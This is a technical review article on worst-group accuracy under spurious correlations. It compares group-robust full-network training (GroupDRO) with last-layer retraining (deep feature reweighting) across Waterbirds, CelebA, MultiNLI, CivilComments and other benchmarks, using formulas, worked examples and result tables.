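# Last-Layer Retraining and Full Fine-Tuning for Worst-Group Accuracy When Groups Are Inferred from Language

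## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the two ways to retrain

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that ties some property of the training examples to their class even though the property does not determine the class. Classifiers readily learn such correlations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. A network like that can score well on average and still fail on examples where the correlation does not hold. Two common repairs are to retrain the whole network with an objective designed to improve accuracy on the examples it gets wrong, or to retrain only its final layer.

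The usual test case is classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of them.

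In this dataset, called Waterbirds, the bird's shape and plumage are the core feature, the property that determines the class. The background is the spurious feature, which correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A group is the set of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The two largest contain 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The other two are minority groups, in which the correlation fails, and they contain only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

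Average accuracy hides failures in groups this small. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a standard network on Waterbirds and measured each group separately. It classified 99.3% of the landbirds on land correctly and 96.3% of the waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of the landbirds on water and 72.6% of the waterbirds on land. If each group counts by its share of the training data, which is the convention for this dataset, the average is 97.3%. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of the four figures, 72.6%. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$,

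$$\mathrm{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\right].$$

### Two training objectives

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Take $n$ training examples with inputs $x_i$ and classes $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the network gives the right class a lower probability. ERM looks for the weights that minimize the average loss:

$$J_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta),$$

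where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ is the mean loss within it. In the second form it is easy to see where the trouble comes from. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so waterbirds on land carry 56/4,795 of the total, or 1.2%, and a network that gets them wrong pays very little for it.

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) replaces the average with a maximum:

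$$J_{\mathrm{GroupDRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta).$$

Now the 56 waterbirds on land matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, and more if their mean loss is higher. An earlier algorithm took the maximum literally and picked out the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and moves the weights gradually. In the mini-batch form that appears in *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition across languages, the algorithm draws a batch, sorts it by group and computes the mean loss of each group. With the renormalization from the original algorithm, two updates follow:

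$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The first update raises the weight of groups with high loss, at a rate set by the step size $\eta_q$. The second is an ordinary gradient step on the reweighted loss. Suppose the four bird groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and waterbirds on land have a loss of 2.0 while the other groups each have a loss of 0.1. After one step, the weight of waterbirds on land is 0.29. After ten steps it would be 0.69 if the losses stayed constant, but in practice the model fits a group better as its weight grows, so the group's loss falls. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) plots the group weights for an algorithm with a similar update. The weights start equal, then rise for the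 minority groups and fall for the majority groups.

The algorithm needs to know the group $g$ of every training example, so it takes triplets $(x, y, g)$, although the finished network does not need $g$ at test time. Sagawa and colleagues already had the group labels for Waterbirds because they chose the backgrounds themselves. Labeling groups in other datasets takes real work. Liu and colleagues point out that, to build groups for a toxic-comment classifier, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

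GroupDRO may not improve WGA if the network fits its training data perfectly, which matters for any comparison with it. A large network can do this, and every group's training loss is then close to zero, so minimizing the largest one has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where ERM and GroupDRO both reached a WGA of 41.1% with default settings. GroupDRO improved on ERM only when they prevented a perfect fit, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. Under the strong penalty, ERM still did poorly on the rare group, with a WGA of 37.8%, while GroupDRO reached 86.7%.

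A simpler alternative is to fix the group weights in advance, typically at the inverse of each group's share. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that both approaches can help and that GroupDRO typically helps more. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, sampling every group equally often gave 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for GroupDRO and 63.7% for ERM. On MultiNLI, a language dataset, equal sampling gave 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while GroupDRO reached 77.7%. ERM's own WGA on Waterbirds varies between experiments. Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% in one table and 63.7% in another table of the same paper, and Liu and colleagues report 72.6%. Tuning and stopping time change it by more than ten points, so a method's gain over ERM is meaningful only within a single set of experiments.

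### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier network consists of a stack of layers that turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer that combines those numbers into one score per class. Last-layer retraining replaces the linear layer with a new one fitted on held-out data that was not used to train the features, and keeps the other layers frozen. The new layer can change how much each feature counts towards a class such as "waterbird", but it cannot add a feature that the network does not already compute. Some variants need group labels, but only for the held-out data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR; Kirichenko and colleagues) needs them because it gives every group equal representation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's appeal as much of the benefit of full fine-tuning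 with a fraction of the computation.

### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence, because the crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used such words. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion or a race. This correlation is by far the weakest of the four. Toxic comments make up 16% of those that mention an identity and 8% of the rest.

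Hill and colleagues give the number of examples in every group. The shares below follow from their counts.

| Benchmark | Group | Training examples | Share of training set | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 11.1% |
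| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 41.7% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 27.7% |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
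| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| | not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 33.1% |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Blond men are both the smallest and the worst group in CelebA. They make up about 1% of the data, and Liu and colleagues' ERM network classified 47.2% of them correctly, compared with an average accuracy of 95.6%. The test set has only 180 of them, so a single photograph can change worst-group accuracy by more than half a point. The smallest group is not always the worst one, though. On MultiNLI, Liu and colleagues' ERM network scored 80.4% on the smallest group, entailment with negation, but 67.9% on neutral pairs with negation.

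The four CivilComments groups in the table come from merging all identities into one yes-or-no attribute. Liu and colleagues instead evaluate on 16 overlapping groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities. GroupDRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so they trained it on the four and tested it on the 16. Other papers use the four for both training and testing, so their WGA figures are not comparable with those measured on the 16.

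Researchers tune their methods on the validation set and often also take the held-out data for last-layer retraining from it. Its group proportions are nearly the same as the training set's in three of the benchmarks, but not in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets to measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. The validation set therefore has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, and its backgrounds don't predict the type of bird. Balancing the classes when refitting the last layer on this set also balances the groups, without any background labels. Hill and colleagues trace one published gain on Waterbirds to this balanced validation set. In an ordinary application, the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, so a Waterbirds result obtained this way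 probably overstates how well the method would work.

### Group labels from text

For text the groups can come from a simple word search. The MultiNLI groups already do: Sagawa and colleagues marked a sentence as negated if it contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Images need a go-between, and the usual one is CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one space of vectors, where a picture lies close to a sentence that describes it. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, fill the template "a photo of a bird in the …" with keywords such as "forest" and "ocean", which they extract from captions of misclassified images. CLIP then assigns each image to the nearest sentence:

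$$\hat{a}(x) = \arg\max_{a}\; \cos\big(f_{\mathrm{image}}(x),\, f_{\mathrm{text}}(t_a)\big),$$

where $t_a$ is the sentence for background $a$, and $f_{\mathrm{image}}$ and $f_{\mathrm{text}}$ are CLIP's two encoders. The class $y$ is already on record, so the pair $(y, \hat{a})$ is the group label, and nobody has had to look at the background.

CLIP will get some of these wrong, and even a small error rate can badly contaminate a small group. If it labels the background correctly for 95% of the waterbirds, it puts about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water in the group "waterbirds on land", which keeps about 53 of its 56 true members. About half of the group that GroupDRO should protect then consists of images where the spurious correlation holds.

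The cases take up three remaining questions in turn. The first is whether the frozen features are enough. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training usually learns the core feature well but weights it badly, so only the last layer needs retraining. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It found that GroupDRO generally corrected more than DFR, and suggests that this is likely because GroupDRO can update every weight. The second question is how much wrong group labels hurt, and whether they hurt one kind of retraining more than the other. The third is how much computation and how many labels each kind needs. In the same study, GroupDRO took longer to converge than DFR and would have needed more computation even without the initial round of ERM training.

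## Deep feature reweighting on a network trained in the ordinary way

Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that a new last layer was enough, although earlier evidence suggested otherwise. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on images with two halves, a handwritten digit and a photograph, each of which predicted the class. Every network relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues argued that such a network can still encode the feature it ignores. They tested this mainly on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, and compared their method with the best ones available in 2022.

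### The procedure

DFR begins with ERM training on the whole training set. This stage uses no group information, except that Kirichenko and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by checking WGA on the validation set. For the image benchmarks, they started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. The aim is to learn features from as much data as possible, including the large majority groups, which are useful even though they are skewed.

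They then pass each held-out image through the frozen layers once and store its features, a list of 2,048 numbers. The network never has to process those images again, so the rest of the procedure takes little compute.

The third step removes the spurious correlation from the data by keeping every example of the smallest group in the held-out set and drawing the same number at random from each of the other groups. On Waterbirds, this gives a balanced subset of the validation set with 133 images per group, or 532 in all, where the background doesn't help to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

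Most of the gain comes from this balancing. Hill and colleagues deleted data to vary the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the ERM training set and the held-out set. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It also reached about the same WGA as training a whole network on equally balanced data, and the two WGAs had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

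The fourth step fits a new last layer to the stored features by logistic regression. Let $z_i$ be the features of example $i$, $y_i = \pm 1$ its class and $S_k$ the $k$-th balanced subset. The new weights $w_k$ and intercept $b_k$ are

$$(w_k, b_k) = \arg\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{i \in S_k} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, 2,048 weights could fit 532 images perfectly in many ways, most of which would use features that have nothing to do with birds. Dropping the penalty lowered WGA from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues choose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ by fitting the layer on half of the validation set and testing it on the other half, then refit on the whole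 set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure on Waterbirds in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, and 65% of the last-layer weights came out as zero.

The final step is to repeat the fit on ten different balanced subsets and average the weights. Blond men make up only 0.9% of the CelebA validation set, so a single subset with four groups of that size uses less than 4% of the images. Averaging brings in more of the majority groups without giving them more influence. Because the model is linear, the averaged weights give the average of the ten scores. On CelebA, one fit gave a WGA of about 85%, and the average of three gave 88.6%.

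Sampling the rare examples more often also balances the groups, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that this worked much less well. A last layer trained that way on the CelebA validation set reached 67.7% worst-group accuracy, against 88.3% for DFR. Some of the gap may come from the training procedure, because they trained the comparison layer by gradient descent for ten epochs instead of using DFR's averaged fits.

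### An example with two features

Suppose the frozen layers turn each image into two numbers, a bird feature and a background feature. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background feature is +2 for water and −2 for land, because in this example the network represents backgrounds more strongly. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "waterbird" if the sum is positive.

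If both weights start at zero, one gradient step of size 1 on the logistic loss, with no intercept, changes each weight by half the average of $y$ times the feature, where $y$ is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. For the bird feature, that product is always +1, so its weight becomes 0.5. For the background feature, it is +2 on the 95% of training images where bird and background match and −2 on the other 5%. The average is 1.8, so the weight becomes 0.9.

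If we now discard both weights and take the same step on a balanced set, the bird weight becomes 0.5 again. The product for the background is +2 as often as −2, so it averages zero and the background weight stays at zero.

| Group | Bird feature | Background feature | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.9 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| waterbird, water | +1 | +2 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
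| waterbird, land | +1 | −2 | −1.3 (wrong) | +0.5 |
| landbird, water | −1 | +2 | +1.3 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| landbird, land | −1 | −2 | −2.3 | −0.5 |

The first classifier is right on 95% of the training images but has a WGA of zero. The second uses the same features and is right on every group. Further training on the balanced set would not restore weight on the background, because the loss there is convex and has the same value for a background weight of $w$ and of $-w$, so its minimum is at zero. Further training on the skewed set would eventually fix the first classifier too, but only because the bird feature in this example is never wrong. Real core features are noisy, so a last layer fitted to skewed data can lower its loss by keeping some weight on the background.

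Real networks can come close to this. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that an image's score is roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the network processes the two largely separately.

The method fails if the frozen layers combine the two properties into one number. Suppose the only feature is their sum, which is +3 for waterbirds on water, −1 for waterbirds on land, +1 for landbirds on water and −3 for landbirds on land. The value for waterbirds on land lies between the two landbird values, so no weight and intercept can separate waterbirds from landbirds.

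### What a biased network encodes

Kirichenko and colleagues studied what a network learns about birds when the background is a strong cue. They built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training images | WGA on ordinary test images | WGA on birds against grey |
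|---|---:|---:|
| background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| birds against grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without mismatched backgrounds did worse than chance on its worst group, but it recognized the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Results were similar on the reverse task, where the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. The 100% version had a WGA of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds with no bird.

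ImageNet training explains much of this result on Waterbirds. When they applied DFR to the ImageNet network without first training it on Waterbirds, WGA was already 88.7%, about four points below the full procedure. When they trained the network from random weights, ERM reached 6.9% and DFR only 53.9%, which they attribute to the small training set of about 4,800 images. CelebA is better evidence that biased training itself produces the core feature. DFR on ImageNet features alone gave 73.1% on CelebA, while replacing the last layer of a network trained on CelebA from random weights raised WGA from 39.8% to 85.0%.

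#### A spurious feature that is much easier to learn

Waterbirds may be an easy case, since the background is not obviously simpler to recognize than the bird. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* had tested a pair of features that differ much more in simplicity. In its MNIST-CIFAR images, one half is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST and the other is a photograph of a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. A network trained only on the photographs classified 95.4% of them correctly, but networks trained on both halves used the digit alone, and replacing the photographs did not change their predictions.

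Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt this test with the photograph as the core feature and the digit as the spurious one. They also made two easier versions, one replacing the photograph with a 7 or a 9, and the other with a coat or a dress from the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST. The spurious digit matched the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, from random weights to rule out any help from ImageNet pretraining. At 100%, WGA was 0%, as the earlier work would predict, because the network followed the spurious digit even when it conflicted with the other half of the image.

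They then fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using a validation set with groups of equal size. At 95% and 99%, it recovered the core feature on all three pairs almost as well as a network trained on the core half alone. At 100%, the 7-or-9 pair still reached about 99% accuracy, but MNIST-CIFAR did not reach high accuracy.

Some of the accuracy that the regression recovers could come from features that the network learned for the top digit and that happen to help classify the bottom half. The control was a network trained on the top digit only, with its last layer refitted to classify the bottom half. Its accuracy was 92.5% on the 7-or-9 pair, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the photographs. At 95% and 99%, the networks trained on both halves did better than the control on every pair. At 100%, they did better only on the 7-or-9 pair. Their accuracy on the clothing and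 the photographs was about the same as the control's, so there is no sign that they learned anything about the bottom half there.

Kirichenko and colleagues state that the claim holds when either the correlation is below 100% or the gap in difficulty is smaller than on MNIST-CIFAR. Other findings on the extreme cases differ on how well the complex features survive. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) uses a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which each digit always appears with the same class of photograph. Its results suggest that simplicity bias can hold back the complex features and also make the network lose the random features it started with. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which takes the top ranks of a spectral analysis as the network's most important features, reports that networks do generally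 respond to the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR.

DFR may also fail when the correlation is slightly below 100%. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), the task is to recognize ten digits, and the background colour matches the digit in 99.9% of the training images. An ordinary network scored 10% on an unbiased test set, which is chance. The paper then searched the trained network for a subnetwork that would classify the digits properly with the other weights switched off. The best one it found scored 15.7%, and a second method that had access to unbiased training data also failed. Only further training of the weights gave a large improvement. This evidence against DFR is indirect, because switching weights off is more restrictive than fitting a new last layer, and a linear classifier might still find the digit in the features.

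When DFR succeeds, the core feature is linearly decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the frozen features separates the classes in every group. This has to be checked again for each new network or dataset.

#### Training data with no minority examples

The other hard case for the frozen features is a network trained without counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training set, trained the network on the rest, and then fitted the last layer on a balanced subset that included the removed examples. On Waterbirds that subset has 56 images per group, or 224 in all. For comparison, they fitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the same data after training the network on all the groups. WGA on the four benchmarks was as follows.

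| Network trained on | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| all groups | from ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| all groups | refitted on balanced training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| majority groups only | from ERM | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| majority groups only | refitted on balanced training data | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

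The most striking result is on CivilComments. Removing the minority groups left only toxic comments that mentioned an identity and non-toxic comments that did not. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, and training a new last layer on the same features raised it to 66.5%.

On three of the four benchmarks, refitting the last layer worked better on features learned without minority examples than on features learned with them. This is probably because of how the refitting works, not because the features are better. A network partly memorizes its training examples, so their features differ from those of new images in the same group. If the last layer is refitted on minority images that the network was trained on, it is fitted to features unlike those it will receive at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this shift when they plotted the features on Waterbirds, and they therefore recommend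 refitting on held-out data. On all four benchmarks, DFR did better when it used held-out validation data than when it reused training data.

### Results on the benchmarks

The main comparison covers Waterbirds and CelebA. It includes JTT, the method from *Just Train Twice*, which trains one network and then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues took the first row and the JTT and GroupDRO figures from Liu and colleagues, and ran the rest themselves.

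| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds WGA | Waterbirds mean | CelebA WGA | CelebA mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM (Liu and colleagues) | validation set, for tuning | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| ERM (base network for DFR) | validation set, for tuning | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| JTT | validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | training set; validation set for tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
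| DFR on training data | training set; validation set for tuning | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 90.6% |
| DFR on validation data | validation set, for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

DFR on validation data roughly matches GroupDRO and needs no group labels for the training set. However, it uses the validation labels more heavily than the other methods, because it fits weights to them as well as choosing settings. When DFR has the same labels as GroupDRO and reuses the training data, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is eight points lower. The version trained without minority examples closes that gap, reaching 89.0%.

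DFR's gain again depends on the ERM baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues also quote results from Idrissi and colleagues, who reran the older methods and got 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA with ERM. DFR beats those figures by seven and nine points, compared with 18 and 41 points over its own base network. GroupDRO reached 87.1% and 86.9% in the same rerun, behind DFR on both datasets.

DFR also lowers mean accuracy by about four points on each dataset relative to its base network. The majority groups dominate that mean, so using the background raises it. On CivilComments, WGA rose from 55.6% to 70.1% while the mean fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MultiNLI, WGA rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, still below GroupDRO's 77.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. These comparisons don't show whether GroupDRO also learns better features, since it changes the features and the last layer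 together.

DFR's result does not depend much on how biased its starting network is. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, the base network's WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, while DFR's ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. However, DFR's lowest WGA came from the network with the lowest base WGA, and it was slightly worse than ImageNet features achieved with no training on birds.

Retraining more of the network on the same balanced validation data did not help. Replacing the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds, the same as replacing one, and 87.2% on CelebA, against 88.3% for one. Replacing the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%. Resetting the whole network and training it on this data alone lowered WGA to 35.6% and 77.8%. This comparison is unfair to full retraining, because a few hundred images are far too few to train a ResNet-50 from scratch. A fairer version started from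 the ImageNet weights and fine-tuned every layer on the balanced validation set, without the training set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each. GroupDRO, which can use the whole training set, is a stronger competitor than any of these.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

The benchmarks were designed to have spurious correlations, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR on biases that networks learn from ImageNet itself. One of these is reliance on backgrounds. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has a version that pastes each object onto a random background. A last layer fitted on the 45,000 original images classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background but 86% on random backgrounds. Fitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds instead improved accuracy on unusual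 backgrounds, including paintings.

They also checked how often a prediction stayed the same when they swapped the background for each of seven others. It stayed the same for 87.5% of images with the original last layer and 92.4% with the new one. Retraining the last layer on a mixture of original and random-background images gave 93.1% and kept most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs. The new layer still relied somewhat on backgrounds, predicting the background's class for 11.2% of images where object and background came from different classes, compared with 14.8% for the original layer.

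The second habit is classifying objects by texture instead of shape. They refitted the last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures. They then measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. Refitting a ResNet-50 raised its shape bias considerably, to about the level of a network trained from scratch on ordinary and stylized images together, but not to the 81.4% reached by a network trained from scratch on stylized images alone. The network trained from scratch on both kinds of image was the most robust to corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones. For a vision transformer with more pretraining, refitting on both kinds of image raised shape bias only from 36% to 39.9%.

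Here, retraining the full network works better than retraining only the last layer. ImageNet networks encode shape, but apparently less thoroughly than a network whose training required it.

### Features that mix core and spurious information

Le and colleagues reproduced the Waterbirds result, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%, and then tried DFR on telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

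DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. They report this as the gain in worst-group accuracy because they define the worst group as the one where ERM did worst. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making that the new worst group. Under the usual definition, worst-group accuracy therefore rose from 64.4% to 77.7%. Mean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

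Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion. Others responded only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and DFR set their weights to zero. But it kept some features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. These are a milder form of the mixed feature in the two-feature example, and a last layer can only keep or drop each one as a whole. This evidence comes from a few example images and from activation maps that Le and colleagues say may be inaccurate. They could not tell whether logistic regression had picked the wrong features or ERM had failed to learn clean ones.

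One way to get cleaner features without retraining the network is to use its earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard core information before the last layer. They select features from every layer, fit a classifier to them, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. These gains suggest that the last layer's features don't hold all the core information in a usable form.

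## Do group-robust networks learn better features?

The DFR results leave open whether GroupDRO raises worst-group accuracy by learning better features than ERM or by weighting similar features better in the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks by both methods, discarded the last layers, and fitted new ones with the same DFR procedure on the same balanced held-out data.

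After this refit, the classifiers differ only in their features. GroupDRO would keep its lead over ERM if it had encoded the core feature better, but would lose it if it had only found better last-layer weights for similar features, because the refit finds good weights for ERM's features too.

### The same refit for every network

Izmailov and colleagues also included two simpler methods, one that samples the training data equally from each class and one that samples equally from each group. For GroupDRO, they searched over the learning rate, the weight decay and a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ that raises the loss of small groups, and kept the setting with the best validation WGA. They did not tune the other methods for WGA, so the tuning favoured GroupDRO.

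They used the four benchmarks and two less familiar datasets. WILDS-FMOW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, grouped by five world regions, and its test images are more recent than its training images. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Its spurious feature is a chest drain, which treats the condition and so appears mostly in patients already diagnosed with it.

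The table gives WGA for ResNet-50 on the images and for BERT, a pretrained language model, on the text. The GroupDRO networks come from the training epoch with the best validation WGA.

| Dataset | ERM, own last layer | ERM, refitted | GroupDRO, own last layer | GroupDRO, refitted | GroupDRO's lead before refit | GroupDRO's lead after refit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% | +21.8 | −1.2 |
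| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% | +46.6 | +1.7 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% | +19.4 | −1.5 |
| WILDS-FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% | +1.7 | +0.9 |

After the refit, GroupDRO's lead over ERM nearly vanished on every dataset where it had one. The same happened with the simpler methods. Sampling every group equally often gave 83.7% on CelebA before the refit and 89.8% after it, about the same as ERM. No method beat refitted ERM by more than two points on any dataset.

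The refit also failed to improve the best GroupDRO networks, which suggests that GroupDRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer. The exception is WILDS-FMOW, where the refit raised GroupDRO from 33.1% to 42.5%. The held-out images there come from the same later years as the test images, so the new layer also adapts to newer photographs.

Training for too long mostly damages the last layer. At the end of training, GroupDRO's WGA on CelebA was 66.3%, 24 points below its best epoch, but refitting the last layer brought it back to 90.4%. For ERM, five epochs were enough for near-optimal WGA after the refit, and further training neither helped nor hurt. Waterbirds is a mild exception, where GroupDRO's WGA after the refit fell from 89.9% at the best epoch to 88.2% at the end.

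Izmailov and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO succeeds largely by weighting features better. The evidence for this is strong where GroupDRO led by 20 points or more, but it can't settle differences of one to three points, because refitting may not find the best last layer. On CivilComments, refitting lowered GroupDRO's WGA from 80.4% to 77.3%. GroupDRO's own last layer is also a linear classifier, so its features allow at least 80.4%. Each balanced subset used for refitting had at most 2,111 comments per group, while GroupDRO's own layer was fitted to all 269,038 training comments. ERM's features may likewise allow more than the 78.8% that refitting reached.

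The MultiNLI result is also less clear than it looks in the table. Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO network reached 77.7%, four points above the GroupDRO network here. A better GroupDRO run might have kept some of its lead after the refit, but nobody refitted Sagawa and colleagues' network.

Izmailov and colleagues could not test GroupDRO on the X-rays, because the training images have no group labels. The X-rays also include no healthy patients with a chest drain, so they could not build a balanced set and refitted on all the validation data instead. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and took the lower of the values for sick patients with and without a drain. The refit raised this value from 68.8% to 71.6% for ERM, and from 71.3% to 72.5% when the classes were sampled equally.

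### What does improve the features

The choice of network and its pretraining affect feature quality far more than the training objective does. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on WILDS-FMOW and CXR-14, all with ERM. On every dataset except CXR-14, WGA after DFR rose roughly linearly with mean accuracy. Mean accuracy requires no group labels, so it is a practical guide to which network to refit.

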